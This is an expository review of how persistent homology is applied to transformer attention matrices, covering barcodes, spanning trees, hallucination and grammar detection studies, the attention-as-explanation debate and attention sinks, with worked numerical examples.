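# Raw attention weights, attention rollout or value-weighted norms as the input to topological analysis of transformers

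## How an attention matrix becomes a graph and a barcode

Topological data analysis describes the shape of data by measuring how many separate pieces it has, whether loops run through it, and over what range of scales those pieces and loops last. Researchers have recently applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. While processing a text, a transformer computes tables of numbers called attention weights, which link each word to the others. Each table can be treated as a network, with words as nodes and weights as the strength of the ties between them, so topological methods can be used on it. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) did this to try to tell machine-written text from human writing, and as far as they knew, they were the first to analyze attention this way.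 Later groups have used much the same method to judge grammar, look for security holes in code and detect when language models make things up.

Nearly all of this work uses the raw attention weights. It is doubtful that these weights alone give a good account of what a model uses, and interpretability researchers have built other token-to-token tables meant to do better. Value-weighted norms multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Attention rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers together, and attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes how much can pass from one token to another. No published study appears to have run the same topological pipeline on the raw weights and all three alternatives, so whether a conclusion drawn from the raw weights would hold for the others has to be judged from theory, worked examples and indirect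 evidence.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

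The attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side. BERT-base, the model in most of the early topological studies, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so 144 in all. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector for that token. To update token i, the head compares i's query with the key of each token j, which gives one score per token, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The result is the raw attention weight aᵢⱼ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of token j's value vector enters the update of token i. The head's output for token i is then a weighted sum:

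oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the model's full width. The formula multiplies this vector by a weight, but the attention matrix contains only the weights.

For a text of n tokens, each head has an n-by-n attention matrix, and row i shows how much token i attends to each token. In BERT, a token can attend to the whole text. In decoder-only models, it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero.

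Each layer adds the heads' outputs to the token's vector through the residual connection. A token's own vector therefore reaches the next layer even when no head attends to it, and the attention matrix does not show this route. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) contrasts a token's first embedding, which carries no context, with the running sum in later layers, which accumulates information from other tokens. A node labeled "river" in a graph from layer 10 therefore stands for a position in the text, and the vector at that position may by then contain much information about other words.

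### From matrix to barcode

The input matrix here is whichever token-to-token matrix goes into the topological analysis. In nearly all published work, it is the raw attention matrix of one head, and the analyst repeats the procedure for every head.

An attention matrix has two numbers for each pair of tokens, one for each direction, but standard topological software takes only one. Symmetrisation replaces the two with one. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) and *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) use the larger number. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) tries the maximum, the minimum, the mean and the product. In a decoder-only model, one of the two numbers is always zero, so the maximum is the other number. The diagonal is ignored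 because the graph has no edge from a token to itself.

The next step assigns a pair with weight w the distance 1 − w, so that stronger ties become shorter edges. The result is the attention graph. This formula suits raw weights, which always lie between 0 and 1, but some alternative matrices can have entries outside that range.

Choosing one cut-off between strong and weak ties would be arbitrary, and Kushnareva and colleagues point out that the number of edges, components and cycles all change with the cut-off. Persistent homology, the central tool of topological data analysis, avoids this choice by using every cut-off in turn. It starts with the tokens alone and adds edges from shortest to longest, producing a sequence of growing graphs called the filtration. When three tokens are all connected to each other, the usual construction also fills in the triangle, and it fills larger groups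 in the same way. The filled object is the Vietoris–Rips complex, or the clique complex of the graph at that threshold. The software records when each connected component merges into another, and when each loop appears and is later filled. The components belong to H0 and the loops to H1, where H stands for homology, the algebra that counts them. Each feature gets a bar from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it ends, and the full list of bars is the barcode.

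In a made-up example with four tokens, A attends to B with weight 0.7 and B attends to A with weight 0.2. The symmetrised weight is the maximum, 0.7, so the distance is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The other symmetrised weights are 0.6 for B–C, 0.5 for C–D, 0.4 for A–D, 0.2 for A–C and 0.1 for B–D.

| Distance | Edge admitted | Components | Independent cycles in the plain graph | Loops with triangles filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
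| 0 | none | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | A–B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | B–C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C–D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | A–D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | A–C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | B–D | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The H0 barcode has three finite bars, of lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and one infinite bar for the component that eventually contains all four tokens. With triangles filled in, the H1 barcode has one bar, from 0.6 to 0.8. The four tokens form a ring at 0.6, and at 0.8 the edge A–C divides the ring into two filled triangles, which closes the hole.

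These "distances" violate the triangle inequality, since the path from A to C through B has length 0.7, which is shorter than the direct distance of 0.8. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) therefore call them pseudo-distances in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. The construction still works because it needs only a symmetric table of numbers, but a loop here is a ring of tokens with strong ties between neighbors and weak ties across the ring, rather than a hole in an underlying surface.

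Papers use different conventions, which can confuse a reader comparing them. In their main text, Kushnareva and colleagues reverse the process, starting with a dense graph and deleting weak edges, so components split instead of merging. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, include an edge at scale ε when its length is at most 2ε, which halves the length of every bar.

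### H0 is a minimum spanning tree

The H0 barcode can be described much more simply using a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a cycle and has the smallest possible total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds one by going through the edges from shortest to longest and keeping each edge that joins two parts that are still separate. An H0 bar ends exactly when a new edge joins two separate components, so the two procedures pick the same edges, which in the example are A–B, B–C and C–D. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof. If several edges tie, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree, but *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that any of them gives the same bar lengths, and that these are also the merge heights in single-linkage clustering, an old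 method of grouping data.

So for n tokens there are n − 1 finite H0 bars, and their total length is (n − 1) − M, where M is the total weight of the maximum spanning tree (the tree of strongest ties). In the example, that is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. Kushnareva and colleagues cut their texts to 128 tokens and write the sum as 128 − M, which matches if the bar that never ends counts as length 1.

The H0 barcode therefore reflects only a small part of the attention matrix. A 128-token text has 8,128 pairs of tokens, and the barcode depends on the weights of just 127 of them. The rest can change freely as long as none becomes strong enough to enter the tree. The barcode also lists lengths without saying which tokens the edges join. Cherniavskii and colleagues illustrate two BERT heads on the sentence "There is snowing today." One head attends mainly to the next token, and its tree is a chain; the other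 attends to the separator token that marks the end of the input, and its tree is a star. A chain and a star whose edges have the same lengths have identical H0 barcodes. A study by You and colleagues, which examines how whole models represent data rather than attention, checks separately whether two trees contain the same edges and whether those edges have similar lengths. The same check makes sense when one input matrix replaces another, since the edge lengths may change while the tree keeps the same edges, or the edges may change while the lengths stay the same.

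### Two counts under one name

The number of independent features in each dimension is a Betti number, written β₀ for components and β₁ for loops. Whether triangles are filled makes a large difference to β₁ but none to β₀, and the literature uses both filled and unfilled triangles.

If the graph is just nodes and edges, β₁ is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus the number of components. Adding an edge never removes a cycle, so this count never falls. It climbs to 3 in the fourth column of the table, while the filled count in the last column rises to 1 and returns to 0, because the filled count responds only to cycles that lack edges across them. The gap widens quickly with sequence length. Once every edge of a 128-token graph has been added, the plain count is 8,001 whatever the weights were, and the filled count is zero.

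A single paper can count loops both ways. Kushnareva and colleagues compute β₁ from the plain graph at fixed thresholds, then take H1 bars from software that fills triangles, and Cherniavskii and colleagues do the same. Perez and Reinauer, however, give the two filtrations separate names. Their "Ordinary" filtration has no triangles, so an H1 bar has no natural end and they set its end to 1. Their "MultiDim" filtration includes triangles. When a study reports that loops matter, it helps to check whether it filled the triangles.

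### What researchers take from each head

A barcode is a list of varying length, which most classifiers cannot take as input, so researchers boil it down to a few numbers per head. Kushnareva and colleagues use the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars that start or end on either side of a threshold, the position of the longest bar, and an entropy that measures how evenly the total length spreads over the bars. Cherniavskii and colleagues get a good deal of use out of the H0 sum and the H0 mean alone. The mean is the safer of the two for texts of different lengths, as the sum grows with the number of tokens. (The number of finite H0 bars, which also turns up in feature lists, is just the token count minus one.)

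At fixed thresholds, studies also compute β₀ and β₁ and count the graph's edges, directed cycles and strongly connected components, which are groups of tokens that can all reach one another along the arrows. Some studies also measure how far the graph is from a template such as "every token attends to the previous one". Perez and Reinauer instead turn each barcode into a small image and pass 288 of these per sentence, two for each of BERT's heads, to an image classifier.

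Research on hallucination, where a model produces false or unsupported output, adds a variant for text that splits into a prompt and a response. Bazarova and colleagues set all distances within the prompt to zero and sum the H0 bars. They prove that this sum equals the length of the shortest set of edges that attaches the response to the prompt. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) apply a related score to generated code and add H1. In their version, a loop connects two prompt tokens through generated tokens, and its bar lasts as long as those generated tokens stay weakly tied to the prompt.

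Some analyses called "topological" do not compute a barcode from a graph of tokens. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, use the term for curvature and degree scores on the attention graph and compute no barcode. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) computes barcodes, but its points are whole attention heads rather than tokens.

### Three kinds of conclusion

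Studies draw different kinds of conclusions from these numbers, and there is no reason to expect changing the input matrix to affect them all equally.

Some conclusions describe the graph's shape. Kushnareva and colleagues, for instance, conclude that attention weight is more concentrated on the edges of the maximum spanning tree for human text and more evenly spread for machine-written text. This can be calculated directly from the attention matrix. They also say that the model focuses on the sentence's structure, but this claim about the model holds only if the weights reflect what the model does with the sentence.

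Other papers attribute functions to particular heads. Cherniavskii and colleagues discuss the linguistic roles of heads, and Bazarova and colleagues describe a handful as "hallucination-aware". Both groups identified these heads by how well their topological scores separated labelled examples, which is evidence that the scores are predictive but doesn't establish what the heads do. A head's score could track hallucination even if the head plays no part in causing or detecting it.

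The remaining kind is a classifier's accuracy at sorting particular texts using topological features from particular attention heads. It is the least demanding of the input matrix, because the features need only differ consistently between the classes. A matrix that gives a poor picture of the model's computation can still meet that requirement.

Symmetrisation, the filtration and the barcode use only the entries of the input matrix, without going back to the value vectors or the residual connection. Ferrando and colleagues note that attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. If a head gives token j a weight of 0.7 but j's value vector is close to zero, almost nothing passes from j, yet the attention graph has a short edge to j. That edge enters the filtration early and probably ends up in the spanning tree.

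## Topological findings that rest on raw attention weights

The table below covers six studies that applied these methods to raw attention weights. The two most relevant to how far these results can be trusted are *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026), which compares topological features with much simpler measurements of the same weights, and *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026), which follows loops from one layer to the next.

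| Study | Models and heads | Weight for each pair | Main features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva and colleagues | BERT, all 144 heads | larger of the two | H0 and H1 bars, counts at thresholds, distances to templates | machine-written text |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, all or selected heads | larger of the two | the same, plus a comparison of two sentences' graphs | grammar |
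| AlMarri | BERT, all 144 heads | average of the two | ten summaries of the H0 bars per head | grammar |
| Bazarova and colleagues | five decoder-only models, at most 10 heads each | the one nonzero weight | H0 sum between response and prompt | hallucination |
| Samaga and colleagues | decoder-only models, heads averaged in each layer | the one nonzero weight | loops that last across layers | hallucination |
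| Voronkova and colleagues | ten code models, all heads | the one nonzero weight | H0 and H1 sums between code and prompt | incorrect code |

### Machine-written text

Kushnareva and colleagues ran BERT on three collections, each half human and half machine-written: web text and the output of GPT-2 Small, Amazon reviews and imitations by GPT-2 XL, and news articles and imitations by GROVER. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the topological features. With all features combined, it classified 87.7% of the web texts correctly, but only 61.1% of the reviews and 63.6% of the news articles. A BERT model trained in full for the task scored 88.7%, 60.1% and 62.9%, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 68.1%, 54.2% and 56.9%. The topological features therefore did about as well as the BERT trained for the task. On reviews and news, neither was far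 above the 50% expected from guessing.

The sum of the H0 bars alone gave 82% on the web texts. The claim that BERT focuses on sentence structure in human writing rests mainly on this sum, which doesn't distinguish a tree that follows the grammar from a star centred on the separator token. BERT only read these texts, so the result describes how its attention responds to two kinds of writing and doesn't directly show how GPT-2 produced its half.

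Kushnareva and colleagues also trained the classifier on text from GPT-2 Small and tested it on text from larger versions of GPT-2. Accuracy with the threshold counts dropped only slightly, less than with the other methods, and they concluded that the structural difference is common to generators of different sizes. This is weak evidence about other generators, because all of those tested belong to one family and used the same sampling method. In a second experiment, they tried to predict properties of a sentence from each head's features. The features carried information about sentence length and syntax tree depth, but lost most of the information about meaning that the heads' own outputs contained.

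### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The standard English test here is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA, a set of sentences from the linguistics literature with expert judgments of whether each is acceptable. Researchers usually score classifiers on it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

Cherniavskii and colleagues trained BERT on CoLA, then fitted a logistic regression to the topological features of its attention. On sentences from the same sources as the training data, the correlation rose from 0.580 for BERT itself to 0.725. On sentences from new sources, it rose only from 0.536 to 0.565. Using just the mean H0 bar length of each head gave 0.635 and 0.542, respectively. In Italian, the correlation also rose more on the development set, from 0.351 to 0.597, than on the test set, from 0.382 to 0.424.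 For the Swedish BERT, the full set of features made the scores slightly worse.

They also tested whether attention graphs can pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The pairs came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast, and the models had no training on grammar judgments. One method compares the mean H0 bar lengths of the two sentences. Another, Representation Topology Divergence, matches the tokens of the two sentences and measures how differently they are connected in the two graphs. The second method, using a vote among selected heads of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for people and 85.4% for the usual approach of comparing the probabilities RoBERTa assigns to the sentences.

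The 88.9% accuracy depends heavily on which heads are selected, since accuracy was 74.3% when all 144 heads voted. The researchers used up to 100 extra labelled pairs for each type of contrast to choose the heads, and reported the best result from five restarts. They wrote that the attention graph encodes grammatical concepts, but testing whether RoBERTa relies on the selected heads would require changing them and measuring the effect on the model's output.

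An analysis of the CoLA classifier also raises doubt about how much its decisions depend on topology. The most influential group of features consisted mainly of the number of edges, the average number of edges per token and the number of components in heads of the last layer. The first two come from counting the weights that exceed a threshold, which requires no topology. Another of the six most influential groups was sentence length.

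### A comparison with simpler statistics

AlMarri tests whether H0 features do better on CoLA than plain statistics of the attention weights, using a BERT model trained on CoLA for one epoch. For each of the model's 144 heads, AlMarri removes padding tokens, rescales each row to sum to one, averages the two weights for each pair of tokens, and computes the H0 barcode. Ten statistics of the bar lengths (the mean, standard deviation, five quantiles, maximum, sum and entropy) summarise each barcode, giving 1,440 features per sentence.

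The competing set has four numbers per head, 576 in all: the average entropy of the rows (how evenly tokens spread their attention), the average attention of tokens to themselves, the average of each row's largest weight, and the average difference between the two weights for a pair of tokens. Both sets go into the same kind of logistic regression, trained on 8,517 sentences. AlMarri also removed duplicates and any test sentence that BERT had seen in training.

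| Classifier | Correlation, same sources (521 sentences) | Correlation, new sources (497 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Attention statistics | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| BERT itself | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |
| Sentence length alone | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are 95% intervals, which AlMarri obtained by repeatedly resampling the test sentences. On sentences from new sources, the H0 features scored clearly below BERT, by 0.107 (interval −0.174 to −0.041). They also scored 0.070 below the attention statistics, but that interval (−0.140 to 0.001) just includes zero. On sentences from the same sources, both intervals include zero.

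The comparison with the attention statistics is therefore very close. When AlMarri dropped two more new-source sentences whose annotations differed between files, the interval became −0.148 to −0.002, which excludes zero. A conclusion that depends on two sentences shouldn't be given much weight. The sentences are also not independent, because they come from only six sources, one of which supplies 210 of the 497. Resampling whole sources instead of sentences widened the interval for BERT's own score from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673. AlMarri couldn't do the same for the H0 features and attention statistics, because only their total scores were available from an earlier run, not the individual predictions.

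The study offers no sign that H0 topology adds anything to simple statistics, though it doesn't establish that simple statistics are better. Nor does it refute Cherniavskii and colleagues, who used more kinds of features, took the larger weight instead of the average, and trained for longer. But their comparisons left open whether simple statistics of the weights would have done just as well, and AlMarri's result makes that a serious possibility.

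### What H0 features retain and lose

AlMarri also proves two facts about these features. The first is that they reveal the length of the sentence. As n tokens give n − 1 finite bars, the sum S and the mean d̄ of their lengths satisfy d̄ = S/(n − 1), and therefore:

n = 1 + S/d̄

In the earlier example with four tokens, the sum is 1.2 and the mean is 0.4, so n = 1 + 1.2/0.4 = 4. The formula works whenever the sum is above zero. A linear classifier can't divide one feature by another, so the proof doesn't show that AlMarri's classifier used length. Length alone was also useless on this test. But a more flexible classifier could recover length exactly from the sum and the mean. Kushnareva and colleagues and Cherniavskii and colleagues also include both among their features.

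The proof depends only on the number of bars, so the token count could also be recovered from value-weighted norms or attention rollout. If two input matrices led to similar accuracy on a task where length is informative, length alone might be the reason.

Averaging the two weights for each pair also hides some differences in direction. Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, each spread their attention evenly, with a weight of 1/3 on every token including themselves. If A then moves 0.2 of its attention from C to B, B moves 0.2 from A to C, and C moves 0.2 from B to A, attention runs mainly in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. In every pair, one weight has risen by 0.2 and the other has fallen by 0.2, so the averages are still 1/3 and the barcode is unchanged, with both finite H0 bars still of length 2/3.

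This happens whenever a change adds to one direction exactly what it takes from the other, keeps every row's total the same and makes no weight negative. The attention statistics do change, since one of them measures the difference between the two directions. AlMarri does not claim that this explains the statistics' higher scores.

The proof applies to averaging the two weights between a pair of tokens. Taking the larger weight, as the earlier BERT studies did, would catch the circular pattern. However, the smaller weight can then fall to zero without changing the graph, provided the token moves that attention to itself, where the graph ignores it. Decoder-only models avoid both problems because the order of the tokens fixes the direction of attention. The hallucination detectors below all use such models.

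### Hallucinations

Bazarova and colleagues' detector, TOHA, uses the H0 sum described earlier as its score, which is high when the response has weak ties to the prompt. They compute this score for every head on a small set of labelled responses, pick the heads (at most ten) that best separate hallucinated responses from correct ones, and average those heads' scores on new text.

They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Mistral-7B, TOHA reached 0.96 and 0.89 on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and CoQA, but only 0.66 and 0.60 on two summarisation datasets. Across all tests, it had the best average rank among nine methods, though with LLaMA-3.1-8B on CoQA it scored 0.84, below the 0.91 of SelfCheckGPT, which generates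 another answer and checks for consistency.

Their ablations suggest that most of the success comes from separating the prompt from the response. Using the spanning tree of the whole graph instead lowered the AUC on CoQA from 0.89 to 0.60 for one model and from 0.90 to 0.75 for another. On MS MARCO, a set of questions with long answers, the AUC fell below 0.4. Ordinary barcode features were no better than simple statistics in some of these tests, which fits with AlMarri's result. In classifiers trained on Mistral-7B, barcode features scored 0.67 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.75 for attention entropy and 0.86 for the prompt–response measure. On CoQA, the scores were 0.69, 0.77 and 0.98, respectively.

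Bazarova and colleagues interpret the score as the novelty of the response relative to the prompt. This interpretation is plausible for tasks where a good answer repeats the source, because many of the heads they select are also copying heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current text. In the selected heads, hallucinated responses often attend strongly to the first token, a common attention sink.

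If no attention weight changes by more than ε, the score per response token provably changes by at most ε. This bound limits the effect of small errors in the weights, but it doesn't ensure a similar score when a different matrix is used. A value-weighted norm can be close to zero where the raw weight is large, and changes of that size could move the score across most of its range.

Samaga and colleagues track how the attention graph changes between layers. They average the attention weights of all heads in a layer and keep the strongest 10% of edges. To compare two consecutive layers, they add the later layer's edges to the earlier graph, then remove the edges absent from the later layer. This technique, zigzag persistence, can follow a loop through both additions and deletions, whereas an ordinary filtration only adds edges. Each bar measures how many layers a loop lasts instead of a range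 of attention weights.

On a set of annotated passages about Wikipedia topics, the best topological features reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for an earlier attention-based method. These figures come from the best of several random seeds, and the topological features averaged about 0.79 over five seeds. The gap between the best run and the average is larger on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where LLaMA-3.1-8B's best run scored 0.733 and the average was 0.659. That average is still higher than the 0.589 of a method based on the eigenvalues of attention graphs. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the eigenvalue method scored 0.748 and the best topological run scored 0.730.

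The proposed explanation is that stable loops show the model consolidating a concept, while many short-lived loops indicate "spurious thought loops". The method provides little support for this. It discards bars that last fewer than five layers, so the shortest-lived loops never reach the classifier. The loops also can't be circular in the sense of circular reasoning, because they appear only when the method ignores the direction of the arrows between tokens. In a decoder-only model, these arrows all point backwards in the text, so following them never leads back to the start.

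Text length is another possible explanation. Samaga and colleagues count loops in the plain graph, without filling triangles. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 token pairs, so keeping the top 10% gives 495 edges. The number of loops in each layer is then 395 plus the number of connected components, whatever the model does. Longer texts have many more loops. How long the loops last can still depend on the model's behaviour, but the study's baselines don't include text length alone, which would have been a useful comparison.

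In their work on code, Voronkova and colleagues compare a topological classifier with rival attention methods and with the length of the generated code. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the HumanEval programming benchmark, the topological classifier reached an AUC of 0.864, against 0.817 for the best rival attention method and 0.585 for length. On the harder BigCodeBench, its lead over the best rival was smaller, with AUCs of 0.692 and 0.676.

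### Prediction does not establish information flow

Several of these studies treat the attention graph as a picture of how information moves through the model. Samaga and colleagues describe each layer's graph as capturing the state of information flow, and Voronkova and colleagues call attention maps a proxy for the model's "thinking process". The evidence for both statements is mainly that the features predict hallucinations. AlMarri notes that predictive performance needs to be tested separately from faithfulness, which is how well a token's score matches that token's actual effect on the model's computation.

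Some of the best evidence for distinguishing error detection from explanation comes from tests that use another model's attention. Samaga and colleagues tested summaries written by LLaMA-2-7B using that model's attention, then ran the same kind of data through two other models. The AUC was 0.734 with LLaMA-2-7B's own attention, 0.729 with LLaMA-2-13B's and 0.745 with Mistral-7B's. Voronkova and colleagues similarly found that Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B was the best source of attention features for code written by most of the models they tried. If another model's attention works just as well, the features probably reflect a property of the text that any competent model can detect, such as how closely it follows the prompt. They don't necessarily show how the original model went wrong.

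A classifier can also be accurate when the explanation of why it works is wrong. Voronkova and colleagues write in one place that a higher divergence means a weaker connection between the prompt and the code, and in another that a low score means the code has become detached from the prompt. These statements contradict each other, but the classifier's accuracy is unaffected because it learns from labelled examples which direction predicts errors. Jalilifard and colleagues found that hallucinated answers came with more diffuse attention in LLaMA and Mistral but with more self-attention in Phi-4 and Qwen3. They interpret both patterns as impaired context sharing, but since the patterns are opposites, neither gives that interpretation much support.

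A more basic problem is that paths in the graph don't always match paths of information. Suppose that in one head, token C attends to B and B attends to A. The graph then connects A to C through B. But all tokens in a layer update at the same time, so C receives B's vector from before B has received anything from A in that layer. Information from A could reach C by this route only over two layers. Components and loops both depend on such chains of edges, so the topology of one layer wouldn't map multi-step flow even if every edge were measured perfectly.

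### Why these studies use raw weights

Studies that use raw weights justify the choice only briefly. Kushnareva and colleagues treat a larger weight as a stronger connection between tokens, and mention earlier work in which spanning trees built from attention weights resembled grammatical dependency trees. That resemblance gives some reason to expect the weights to carry information about grammar, but it does not show whether they match what BERT uses. Cherniavskii and colleagues adopt the same construction. Bazarova and colleagues cite its use in previous topological studies, and Voronkova and colleagues cite the success of those studies at classification.

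Bazarova and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues on analysing attention with vector norms, but only as a source for other features of the attention matrix. Jalilifard and colleagues write out the formula in which weights multiply value vectors, but calculate their features from the weights alone. Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that averaging heads may hide a single unusual head and that their method ignores the feed-forward layers, but they don't discuss the value vectors.

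The studies of machine-written text, grammar, TOHA and loops across layers don't try a second input matrix either. Their robustness checks cover most of the later steps in the pipeline by varying the classifier, the number of heads, the share of edges and the way of summarising a barcode.

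## Why raw weights can mislead, and what attention sinks do to the graph

In 2019, before attention weights were used in topological analysis, two pairs of researchers argued over whether the weights explain a model's predictions. Only part of that argument applies to the graph of a single head. Attention sinks are a separate problem. These tokens receive a large share of attention whatever the text, and a strong enough sink determines much of the barcode by itself.

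### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using models that weren't transformers. In most of these models, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, a single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer made a prediction from it.

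They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was based on how far the prediction moved when they removed one word at a time. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and word removal. Gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

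Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights of trained models, both by shuffling them at random and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights moved the prediction by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations, at least in recurrent models.

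Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights only after training, and had computed separate adversarial weights for each text. This gives the search much more freedom than a model has, because a model computes its weights for every text from the same learned parameters. Adversarial weights that work for one review may be weights that no trained model would produce across a whole dataset. The agreement test also assumes that a valid explanation must agree with gradient and word-removal measures, which is debatable, since Jain and Wallace themselves call those measures insufficient for interpreting a model.

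### What carries over to one head's graph

The agreement test compares a single attention weight per word with the effect of removing that word on the final prediction. A weak correlation counts against inferring from the graph's shape which words led the model to its decision. A barcode describes one head's weights and involves no prediction, so the weak correlation doesn't contradict a statement such as "this head's spanning tree is a star".

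Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler encoder in which each word's vector depends on that word alone, and the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. It was probably lower with the recurrent network because that network had already mixed neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight on the vector for "waste" was partly a weight on the words around it. Transformers mix words too, so in graphs from later layers, a node labelled with one word also partly represents other words.

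Different attention weights can also produce the same output within a single head, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes the graph but not the output. In long texts, some change of this kind is always possible. The value vectors of a BERT-base head span at most 64 dimensions, so keeping the output fixed puts at most 64 linear conditions on a change to a row of weights, and keeping the row's total at one adds another. With 128 tokens, the row can therefore change in at least 128 − 65 = 63 independent directions without affecting the output. These changes may be small, because no weight can fall below zero, but two attention matrices can still have different barcodes while everything after them in the model stays the same.

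Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is also relevant here, because the trained query and key matrices produce only one of these tables for a given text. The barcode fairly describes how the head distributes its attention, but not what it passes on. *Contribution Weights*, a 2026 conference paper, criticises attention weights for neglecting the value vectors and proposes a score that combines the attention weight with the value vector's length and its alignment with the layer's output.

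### Why softmax encourages sinks

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) report in *What are you sinking?* that the first token typically receives 30–40% of the attention in models such as LLaMA and Mistral. In BERT, the sinks are the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input.

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token contains anything it responds to. Putting that weight on a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. The softmax also exaggerates differences between scores. For example, if the first token's score is 5 higher than the score of each of 20 other tokens, it gets 88% of the attention. Researchers found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

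The softmax alone doesn't determine which token becomes the sink. In a decoder-only model, the first token is an obvious candidate because it is the only one that every token can attend to. Ruscio and colleagues interpret sinks as reference points that help the model keep its vectors in a stable coordinate system. They attribute the first token's role partly to rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position and leaves the first token unrotated. This part of the explanation is unconvincing because the score between two tokens under rotary encoding depends on the difference between their angles, so an angle of zero gives a token no advantage.

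### A strong sink leaves no loops

Let w(i, j) be the symmetrised weight between tokens i and j. Suppose that some token s has ties to both i and j at least as strong as the tie between them, for every pair of other tokens:

w(s, i) ≥ w(i, j) and w(s, j) ≥ w(i, j)

At any stage of the filtration, if the edge i–j is present, the edges s–i and s–j must be present too. So every token that has an edge has one to s. If a group of tokens are all joined to each other by edges, adding s gives a larger group that is also fully joined, and the Vietoris–Rips construction fills it in. The result is a cone with s at its tip, plus any tokens that don't have edges yet.

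A cone has no holes because it can shrink along straight lines to its tip, and isolated points have none either. This holds at every threshold, so there can be no H1 bars.

The condition also determines H0. The star that connects s to every other token is a minimum spanning tree, because adding an edge i–j would mean removing s–i or s–j, and neither is weaker than i–j. The finite H0 bars therefore have lengths 1 − w(s, i), one for each token i other than s. In a decoder-only model whose sink is the first token, w(s, i) is the attention from token i to the first token. The mean H0 bar length, one of the most useful features in the BERT studies, would then be one minus the average attention from later tokens to the sink.

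Suppose we add a fifth token, S, to the four-token ring from the first worked example. If S takes 60% of each token's attention, the other weights shrink to 40% of their previous values.

| | Without S | With S |
|---|---|---|
| Ring edges | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 |
| Edges across the ring | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.04 |
| Edges to S | none | 0.6 each |
| Finite H0 bars | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
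| H1 bars | 0.6 to 0.8 | none |

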